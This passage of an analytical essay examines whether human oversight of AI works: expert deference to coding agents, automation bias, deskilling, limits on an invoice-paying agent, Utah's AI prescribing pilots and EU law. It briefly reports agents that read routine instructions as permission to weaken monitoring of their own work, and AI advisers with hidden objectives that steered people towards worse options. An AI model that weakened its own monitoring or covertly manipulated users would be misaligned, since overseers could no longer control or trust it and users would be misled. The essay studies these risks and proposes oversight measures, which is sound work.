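The analysts who used AI did better work than those who did not. Of the 61 people recruited, 11 chose to work without it. Reviewers who did not know who had used AI found serious flaws in methods or code in 6 of those 11 analyses and in 3 of the other 50. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. A gap in flaws that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The main worry is self-selection, because people who turn down a coding agent may differ in skill, habits or effort from people who accept one. The researchers would have had to assign the tool at random to find out how much of the gap it caused.

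Even so, the comparison makes it harder to recommend that experts work alone. Greenfields might reasonably prefer a sound analysis built on the agent's preferences to an unsound one that was entirely the analyst's own.

### Persuasion or deference

Agreeing with the agent was not in itself a mistake. Both options were defensible, the agent argued honestly, and professionals often change their minds after talking to colleagues. An analyst who is persuaded by a good argument chooses for a reason they now hold, but one who goes along because the agent probably knows best, or because arguing would take time, has little more than formal authority over the choice. The trial can't distinguish these two cases, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

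The repeated arguments suggest that many analysts had at least taken in the agent's reasoning. But they may have used it only afterwards, when they had to give a reason in the questionnaire. On 39 per cent of the decisions, KIberblick reports, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like going along with the agent. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

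This last fact complicates the defence that the analysts were persuaded. An analyst who heard only the case for measuring the crop per hectare could reasonably accept it, but would just as reasonably have accepted the case for measuring it against costs if the coin had landed the other way. So even if every analyst was persuaded, the coin toss determined which reasons they heard, and they had less authority over the result than they believed.

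Other experiments show that people also follow AI advice when it is bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, and between 76 and 87 per cent of participants still called them helpful. The participants were not experts and the advisers had no duty of honesty, so the result is weak evidence of how analysts respond to a fair argument. It does show that people can't be relied on to notice when advice stops serving them.

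Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong by design, and always let them decline to answer. When AI was available, almost nobody declined, whether they had asked for the advice or it was displayed automatically. People with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When people earned money for correct answers and lost it for errors, they sought and followed the advice less. This fits the idea that people were deferring to the AI better than the idea that it persuaded them, because higher stakes don't make an argument weaker, though they may make people read it more carefully. It also suggests that the analysts might have resisted more if their reputations had been at risk.

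A better trial would vary how the agent supports its preferred option. One group of analysts would get only a stated preference ("I'd use yield per hectare"), a second would also get a sound argument for it, and a third would instead get an empty reason, such as the column coming first in the file. A fourth group would get the best case for each option and no stated preference. If analysts still agreed with the agent about 86 per cent of the time when it gave no reason or an empty one, they were deferring to it. If agreement fell towards 50 per cent in those groups and stayed high only with a sound argument, they were being persuaded.

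The researchers could also put a relevant fact in some analysts' background papers, such as board minutes in which members complain about rising costs. If analysts decide for reasons, those who have the minutes should resist an agent that argues for yield per hectare more than those who don't. Finally, the researchers could show each analyst the opposing case after the choice. Analysts who had been persuaded should be able to answer it or explain why they now find it convincing. The most likely result is a mixture of persuasion and deference, with more deference on choices that analysts find dull.

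### Questions with right answers

When a question has a right answer, researchers can test whether a person and an AI system are more accurate together than either is alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI generally beat people without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were more accurate than the AI and to worsen results when the AI was more accurate.

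Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated why. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the system did not have. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The system was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses, while the clinical history did.

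The radiologists' answers moved towards the system's predictions. Their diagnoses improved when the predictions were very confident and got worse when the predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

The second error, counting the same evidence twice, is more damaging because it can leave a radiologist worse off than with no help, whereas giving a good prediction too little weight only wastes some of its value. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia, then notices a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The probability rises to 75 per cent. The AI system then reports evidence of the same strength. If the radiologist treats this as new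 evidence, the odds become nine to one, a probability of 90 per cent. But if the system was responding to the same shadow, its report adds no information and the correct probability is still 75 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless doctors can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Doctors would then have full authority over some cases and none over others, which is clearer than asking them to supervise everything. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, so its accuracy is outdated, but double counting is a mistake in human reasoning that a more accurate system doesn't remove.

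General practitioners also gave AI too little weight. In an experiment with 372 Danish doctors on the risk of a urinary tract infection, an AI diagnosis influenced them less than an equally informative rapid test did, according to DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026).

Doctors discount AI, while analysts follow it 86 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the doctors had their own view of the patient and received only a prediction, while the analysts often had no view yet and received an argument from an agent that was also writing their code. On 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. If this explains the difference, experience with medical AI is a poor guide to how much authority people will keep when they work with agents that talk.

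There is less evidence on whether people make the much stronger systems of 2026 more accurate. In the approvals experiment, human testers would have added almost nothing to what the classifier caught alone. The analyst trial provides no evidence either way, because nobody compared its analyses with ones the agent produced alone.

Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals think aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test from a large American company's hiring process. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often resisted delegating, broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. With 20 people this is only suggestive, but it is the clearest sign here of expertise protecting someone's judgement.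 It need not conflict with the analyst trial, because examining an agent's output closely can expose an invalid solution but not a preference for one of two valid ones.

### Losing the skill to disagree

An expert can overrule an AI system only if they can still do the work well enough to notice its mistakes. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. The best-known evidence of deskilling among AI users comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

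Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). Nineteen doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, then did some examinations with AI and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

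However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors were also busier. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including 734 with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it hints that something besides lost skill had changed. The study justifies concern and a better experiment, but it can't establish that three months of AI made experienced doctors worse.

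Randomised experiments avoid this problem but have mostly tested shorter use. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, and Liu and colleagues suggest that they had come to expect immediate answers, so their willingness to struggle probably declined before their skill did. This could matter as much as lost skill for an overseer, who needs persistence to find the fault in a plausible analysis.

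Dolan (2026), in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them*, describes a three-month experiment with 133 American patent lawyers. An AI writing assistant improved their drafts, and junior lawyers' drafts improved the most. The lawyers later did a task without it, and the results suggest that whether such a tool builds skill or substitutes for it depends on the person's prior expertise. An employer who looked only at the assisted drafts would see the juniors catching up but would not learn whether they could work alone.

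An average can hide such differences in accuracy too. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers who worked with and without an older kind of computer aid. With the aid, the six most skilled readers, whom a hospital would most want to rely on when the software fails, became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers.

### Agreement among experts who share a model

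Organisations often ask several experts for an opinion because agreement between people who worked separately is evidence that they are right. The evidence is weaker if the same source influenced them all. Suppose five regional governments each hire an analyst to evaluate the same kind of farm service, and analysts without AI would split evenly between two ways of measuring productivity. All five would choose the same measure about 6 per cent of the time. If they all used a model that recommends one measure, and each followed it 86 per cent of the time, all five would agree 47 per cent of the time. A minister who received five matching reports would think she had five independent opinions, although the agreement might come mostly from the model.

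The analysts could all make the same choice without copying one another, and each could sincerely defend it. IT之家 reports that the researchers therefore warn of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews. If a company's safety staff and its outside assessors consult the same model about how to test a new system, the second review will be less independent than it looks.

How serious this is depends on how uniform the agents' choices are, and the evidence on that is mixed. One agent chose the same options in 91 per cent of runs. But in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that AI analysts working entirely on their own reproduced much of the variety seen when human research teams test the same hypothesis on the same data.

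*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers. In an earlier study, 73 teams of researchers had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same question and data to Claude Code and to OpenAI's agent Codex, 20 times each. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, nearly three times as many as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams' estimates.

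These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate trying methods from choosing among results. An agent can fit 53 models and still favour the same one whenever it must name a main result. In the immigration study, choosing among results was also the easiest step to bias. When a prompt told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10 to 90 per cent, although the estimates hardly changed. If an agency gives all its analysts the same prompt, the prompt could therefore create false agreement as effectively as a shared model.

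Buying from several AI companies would help only partly. The two agents came from different companies, but both differed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale.

### Asking first, and arguing both sides

One proposed remedy is for the agent to ask what the expert thinks before it gives its own view. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar delay for people who approve agents' actions. The trial suggests that this would help modestly. Of the analysts who had already taken a side, 94 per cent kept to it when the agent agreed and 40 per cent when it disagreed. If the coin made the agent agree in half of those cases, analysts sided with it in about 77 per cent of them, compared with 86 per cent of all choices. Part of that difference may arise because analysts who volunteer an opinion early differ from the others.

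In one of the radiology experiment's three designs, doctors always gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected accuracy.

Asking first also leaves a record, which is useful even if analysts don't stick to their original choice. If an analyst writes down "yield per unit of cost" and the report then uses yield per hectare, a colleague can see that the choice changed and ask why. Across a hundred reports, a manager could count how often people switch towards the agent's choice and whether they ever switch away from it. A questionnaire afterwards can't supply this information, given how the analysts explained themselves. One drawback of asking first is that someone with no opinion will write down a guess and then defend it just because they wrote it.

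The other remedy is for the agent to give the strongest case for each option. This directly addresses the one-sidedness that made the coin so powerful, and I expect it to help more than asking first.

However, no experiment with experts has yet compared the two. The agent would still write both cases, so it could make one weaker. An analyst short of time may also read two good arguments and ask which one the agent recommends.

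In quantitative work, an analyst can apply the same idea more thoroughly by having an agent run every combination of choices. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses, which an agent can run in minutes. The analyst could then tell the board that, say, 9 of the 16 put the gain above 4 per cent, 4 put it below 3 per cent, and the result depends mainly on whether productivity means crop per hectare or crop per pound. Turner likewise wants to be able to explain how the conclusions would change under the alternatives before signing an analysis. Somebody still has to decide which analyses are reasonable enough to include, and decide in advance what pattern of results would justify extending the service. Otherwise, the agent's preferences will influence the outcome at those points.

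KIberblick also suggests that organisations decide which judgements people really need to make themselves and set aside time for those. At Greenfields, one such judgement was whether to use land or money as the measure of productivity. It arguably belonged to neither the analyst nor the agent, and the board could have settled it in a few minutes if anyone had asked.

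## Can limits set in advance replace constant attention?

Limits on an AI agent let someone make a decision while there is time to think, and software then applies it to every later action, however tired people are by then. A definition of "productivity" from the Greenfields board would have settled one of the analysts' choices in advance in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such limits, and the limits look more attractive after Anthropic's August comparison, in which people stopped few dangerous commands. But people still have to decide what the limits are, and their judgement can be wrong.

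### The decision inside each limit

Least privilege means giving an agent access only to what it needs for its task. The coding agent that has no password to the web shop's live database works under this limit. Somebody has to define the task before they can decide what access to withhold, and an employer who can't say what an agent is for will be tempted to give it access to everything its user can reach.

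A budget caps the money or time an agent may use. Whoever sets the cap decides how much they are prepared to lose before a person checks the agent's work. The cap limits the damage but doesn't improve the agent's choices, since it counts £500 the same whether the agent spends it well or wastes it.

Designers can also make actions reversible, for example by having the agent move files to a bin instead of deleting them. They must then decide which mistakes the organisation can accept, and how long each one must stay correctable. Reversibility gives people more time to notice a mistake, but they still have to look for it before that time runs out.

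An automatic stop halts the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold. For example, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row. People have to choose the measurement and the threshold, which means guessing in advance what trouble will look like.

People can decide whether to halt a task while the agent is running, but they need to settle beforehand who may stop it, how that person will learn that they should, and what happens to half-finished work. If someone stops an agent after it has taken money out of one account but before it has paid the money into another, the result may be worse than if the agent had carried on.

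### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building firm receives 400 invoices a month, worth £320,000 in all. An agent matches each invoice to an open order and pays it. The firm's accountant sets these limits:

- The agent can read invoices and orders and can pay suppliers on an approved list, using the bank details recorded there. It can't edit the list.
- It can pay at most £5,000 at a time and £25,000 a day. Larger invoices go to the accountant.
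- Every payment waits 24 hours before it leaves the bank, and the accountant can cancel it during that time.
- The agent stops and calls the accountant if an invoice is more than 30 per cent above that supplier's average for the past year.
- The accountant or a named deputy can halt the agent at any time, which freezes waiting payments and cuts off its access to the bank.

| Error | What the limits do | Result |
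|---|---|---|
| The agent reads £1,250.00 as £125,000 | The £5,000 cap blocks the payment | Prevented |
| A false email gives new bank details for a supplier | The agent can't edit the list | Prevented |
| The agent reads £480 as £4,800 | The unusual amount triggers the stop | Prevented, if the accountant reads the invoice |
| A supplier sends the same £2,400 bill twice, with different numbers | Both payments wait 24 hours | Recoverable |
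| A cleaning company raises its bill by 3 per cent every month | Nothing | Missed |
| The agent pays for a roof that leaks | Nothing | Missed |
| The agent pays bills early and leaves too little for wages | Nothing | Missed |

The accountant can cancel the second £2,400 payment at no cost if they check the queue that day. After that, the firm has to ask for its money back, and a supplier that has gone bankrupt may never return it.

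The last three errors get through because the limits allow each step. The cleaning company's order names no price, and its bill never exceeds the previous year's average by more than 21 per cent, so the stop doesn't trigger. Over twelve months the bill grows from £2,000 to about £2,850, and the firm overpays by about £5,200. The site manager has told the roofer by telephone that the firm won't pay until the leak is fixed, but nobody has told the agent.

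Even if every payment is legitimate, the total can leave the firm unable to pay wages. The firm has £110,000 in the bank on Monday and owes its staff £60,000 on Friday. The agent finds that many suppliers give a discount for early payment, so it pays £25,000 of genuine bills every day. By Thursday evening it has committed £100,000 to bills the firm did owe, leaving only £10,000 of Monday's balance for wages.

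The accountant could add a rule for each case, such as a minimum bank balance, but only after thinking of the case or suffering the loss. A person who read a monthly page of totals for each supplier, beside a forecast of the firm's cash, would have a fair chance of spotting the cleaning bill and the wages without having thought of either beforehand. A human over the loop does this kind of review, which takes far less attention than approving 400 payments but still takes some. The roof would go unnoticed unless the site manager also read the page.

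### What a tighter limit costs

The accountant could lower the cap on single payments from £5,000 to £1,000, which would cut the firm's largest possible loss on one unreviewed payment by four fifths. But if 20 invoices a month exceed £5,000, 120 exceed £1,000, and each takes ten minutes to check, the accountant's work would rise from about three hours a month to 20. The lower cap would also risk the approval fatigue that the limits were supposed to avoid, because nearly all of the 100 extra invoices will be fine.

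So the tightest limit isn't always the safest. A sensible accountant would keep tight limits where errors could be large or permanent, and let the agent make small mistakes that the firm can correct.

### Why limits loosen

A steel supplier whose bills are always about £7,000 complains of late payment, and the accountant exempts it from the cap. Two more suppliers ask for the same. By the end of the year, it is simpler to raise the cap to £10,000 for everybody. Each exception was reasonable, but the accountant hears from suppliers whose payments the cap delays and never hears about the losses it prevents.

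The agent's good record then becomes an argument for more freedom, even though part of that record is due to the limits. After a year in which the agent could pay no more than £5,000, the firm doesn't know how it would handle a £50,000 invoice. The firm could find out by letting the agent propose larger payments without making them, and comparing its proposals with the accountant's independent decisions. Exceptions to the limit could also expire after three months unless somebody renews them, so that the stricter limit returns by default.

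### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah combines several of these limits. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering adults in the state AI-chosen prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can select only from pre-approved treatment pathways. It offers creams and other topical treatments but no oral medicines.

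This short list applies the principle of least privilege to medicine, and it probably does more for safety than anything else in the pilot. Doctors and officials decided beforehand that a wrong choice among these treatments would rarely do serious harm, so the list protects patients even when no doctor is checking.

Physician review loosens in three stages, according to the company's account quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 more, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10 per cent sample every month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a clinician. ASCO AI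 in Oncology instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The difference matters because a review after the prescription is issued can't prevent a mistake, and its timing determines how long a patient uses the wrong cream.

The state has guarded against the kind of drift that affected the invoice cap. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and covers only the services in the company's proposal, which the parties can change only in writing and with every party's signature. It also bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Even so, the pilot already faces pressure to expand. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*,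 that he hopes to include patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. The company is also exploring birth control.

Utah's earlier pilot, which the company Doctronic began in January, covers renewals of about 190 common drugs. It excludes controlled substances and, for now, injections. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still approving every renewal after seven months, so a staged plan need not loosen oversight quickly. But the company hopes to add drugs later and says it can "tune the system" to approve more requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes a warning from Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption without facing the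 original scrutiny. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that the staged design itself makes human review episodic.

That objection is strongest if the reviews before the change were catching errors that nobody would catch afterwards. Results from Doctronic's first five months give a rough estimate of how many there might be. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed 91 per cent of the time, and either the first or a second physician agreed 97 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and for about 22 of them neither physician would be satisfied with the information it had gathered. If physicians reviewed only a 10 per cent sample, they would see about two of the 22, after the patients had received their drugs.

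Most of those 22 might be harmless. The Utah Department of Commerce's status report on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the company had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. The system also errs towards caution. Physicians considered 31 per cent of its escalations unnecessary, which would be about 87 per 1,000 requests. The state's AI office welcomed this caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

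### What evidence should allow each step

To move to its next stage, Nolla Health needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company was right to state these targets publicly, but they are weaker than they look.

Doctronic's system would fail a 95 per cent agreement test if only the first physician's verdict counted, but would pass if either physician's approval were enough. A hundred cases are a fair test of the average, since a system with a long-run approval rate of only 90 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. But automation bias may inflate agreement, even when two physicians review independently of each other. Some of the reviewers also have a stake in the result, as Fadul is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot.

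The absence of serious harm in such a small group is weak evidence of safety. If serious harm affected one patient in 200, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing no cases among the first 100 patients and a 5 per cent chance among 600. A harm that affected one patient in 5,000 would usually not appear even among 600 patients.

Physicians could provide better evidence for ending advance approval by prescribing from the same images and questionnaires before they see the system's choice. The company could also insert known errors into the reviews, as researchers did with mammograms. If the reviewers miss most of them, ending their approval would remove little protection, but their past agreement with the system was also weak evidence that it was safe. The state should require that an error can still be corrected by the time someone is likely to find it. Acne creams probably meet this condition,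 since patients check in weekly and can stop using a cream that irritates their skin.

Moving from full review to sampling requires larger numbers of cases. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong. A random sample of 100 would miss all 10 about 35 per cent of the time. The state would also need a threshold at which full review resumes, and separate results for different groups of patients, in case a good average hides bad advice for some of them.

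Extending the system to birth control or to patients aged 13 would need a new trial from the first stage. Success with acne creams shows only how the system performs when it can do little harm, just as the invoice agent's record covers only small payments. There should also be evidence of benefit. In its report on Doctronic, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The argument that looser review would improve access to care is incomplete until someone has measured that access.

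### Promises about stopping

Some companies want to build respect for limits into the models themselves. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

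Microsoft published the code as a draft for comment and had not trained any model on it. The company intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). So far these are statements of intent. A company that wanted customers to rely on them could publish how often its models stopped on command in realistic trials, how long they took to stop and what state they left the work in.

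A model trained to accept shutdown is useful, but a halt is stronger if it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. When the building firm's accountant cuts off the agent's access to the bank, the halt works whether or not the agent has understood the message to stop.

A model trained to respect the rules also needs a way to recognise them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. The people who wrote such instructions may never have thought about monitoring. A specification therefore has to state what the agent must leave alone as well as what it should achieve, and no ordinary request should be able to change those limits. If the accountant types "clear the backlog by Friday", the agent should not be able to treat the daily cap as part of the problem to be solved. It is safest to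 keep the cap, the 24-hour wait and the stops in a system that the agent can't edit, and to let only a named person change them.

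## Does a legal duty to involve a person give that person real power?

A company can drop the limits it sets on its own AI systems, which is why many lawmakers prefer to require human involvement by law. They then have to describe the person's job in words that an inspector or a judge can apply. Inspectors and judges can easily establish that somebody approved a decision, but they have much more difficulty establishing that the person could have decided otherwise.

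### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit would normally qualify. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

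These protections apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose a lender's software refuses 3,000 applications a month. If the lender admits that the refusals are fully automated, it has to offer human review. If one applicant in ten asks for a review and a proper one takes half an hour, staff will spend 150 hours a month on reviews, which costs €3,750 at €25 an hour. The lender could instead have a clerk confirm every refusal at 20 seconds each, which would take less than 17 hours and cost about €420. If the clerk's confirmation took the refusals outside Article 22, the lender would save over €3,300 a month by adding a clerk who changes no decisions, and 300 applicants a month would lose a proper review.

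Guidance from European data protection authorities, revised in 2018, says that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, but it also permits more of these decisions than the GDPR does.

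In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a different way of avoiding Article 22, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA only outlined its method and withheld the details as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

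The judges looked at what determined the outcome, regardless of who signed the letter, and this comes close to a test of effective authority. But they did not define "strongly". The judgment helps applicants by making the credit agency answerable, though it gives the lender's clerk no new power.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, approaches the problem from the side of design. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, education, credit, policing and public benefits. Suppliers must build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The supplier can build the measures into the product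 or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
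- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Two reviewers could still miss most errors. If each stopped 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers in Anthropic's approvals experiment did with dangerous commands, together they would stop about 25 per cent if their mistakes were independent, and fewer if the same lookalikes fooled both.

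Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

These articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. An overseer who can override and stop the system has causal power, and one who understands its limits and output has epistemic access. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because a warning in a manual would not necessarily have helped the radiologists who followed false suggestions on mammograms. The articles also set no definite time or performance targets, so a company could give its staff an override button and a day of training, then allow them a minute for each case. A judge might find that a minute is not adequate "support", but the company could reasonably hope to win.

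Suppliers can sometimes avoid Article 14 altogether by arguing that a product on the high-risk list isn't high-risk because it only does preparatory work or doesn't materially influence the decision. This exception isn't available for systems that profile people. For other systems, it gives suppliers a reason to describe the human reviewer as the real decision-maker, just as Article 22 does.

Companies don't have to comply with any of this yet, because legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI that manufacturers build into other regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*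 explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26.

The extra time is partly for a committee that is writing technical standards. Once the EU has published them, authorities will presume that a company following them complies with the Act. The standards could therefore make up for what Article 14 lacks by requiring suppliers to measure how many of a system's errors its overseers catch. If the standards only list design features, companies will be able to comply even if their oversight doesn't work.

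### A dozen mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, collected evidence on this risk. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers too optimistic. They include the beliefs that a system will hand over to a person in unusual cases, that people and machines naturally make up for each other's weaknesses, that explanations improve oversight, and that operators know what to do and are free to do it.

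A Polish case shows how an employer can take away power that the rules grant. Between 2014 and 2019, the country's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. The regulations let advisers change the classification, so on paper a person made every decision. In practice, advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the system. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from their superiors.

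In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the main obstacle to proper human review was what managers rewarded. Software compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and produced debt notices wherever the two differed. Staff were responsible for checking the notices but had targets for how many they issued, so many approved notices without a proper review. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, since staff could in theory have overridden the software. It also describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

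The paper's most useful proposal is a "presumption of automation". Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and says explicitly that it is not interpreting the law. If legislators adopted the presumption, they would reverse the lender's incentive, because the lender would have to show that its clerk made a difference. That would be hard if the clerk spent 20 seconds on each refusal.

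Under this approach, high agreement with a system is a reason to suspect that people are deferring to it, but not proof. An outside audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger of domestic violence, found that officers followed its assessment in 95 per cent of cases, but that could be because they were deferring to it or because it was usually right.

### Ben Green's two objections

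In a 2021 paper, Ben Green examined whether lawmakers had grounds for expecting human oversight of government algorithms to work. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule an algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green first objects that people can't do what any of these policies asks of them. They are poor at judging which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the result less accurate or less fair. For example, Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges in Kentucky set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. The judges had real discretion, and their use of it left some defendants worse off, which is a problem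 for policies that focus on whether officials are free to disagree.

His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. For example, Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed courts to keep using such scores, with written warnings, partly because judges can disregard the scores. The court did not measure how often judges do so. Its ruling also left the program's method secret, although that secrecy was the substance of Loomis's complaint.

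Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one for the decision at all and to present evidence that the people it plans to rely on can oversee the algorithm. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic body approved it.

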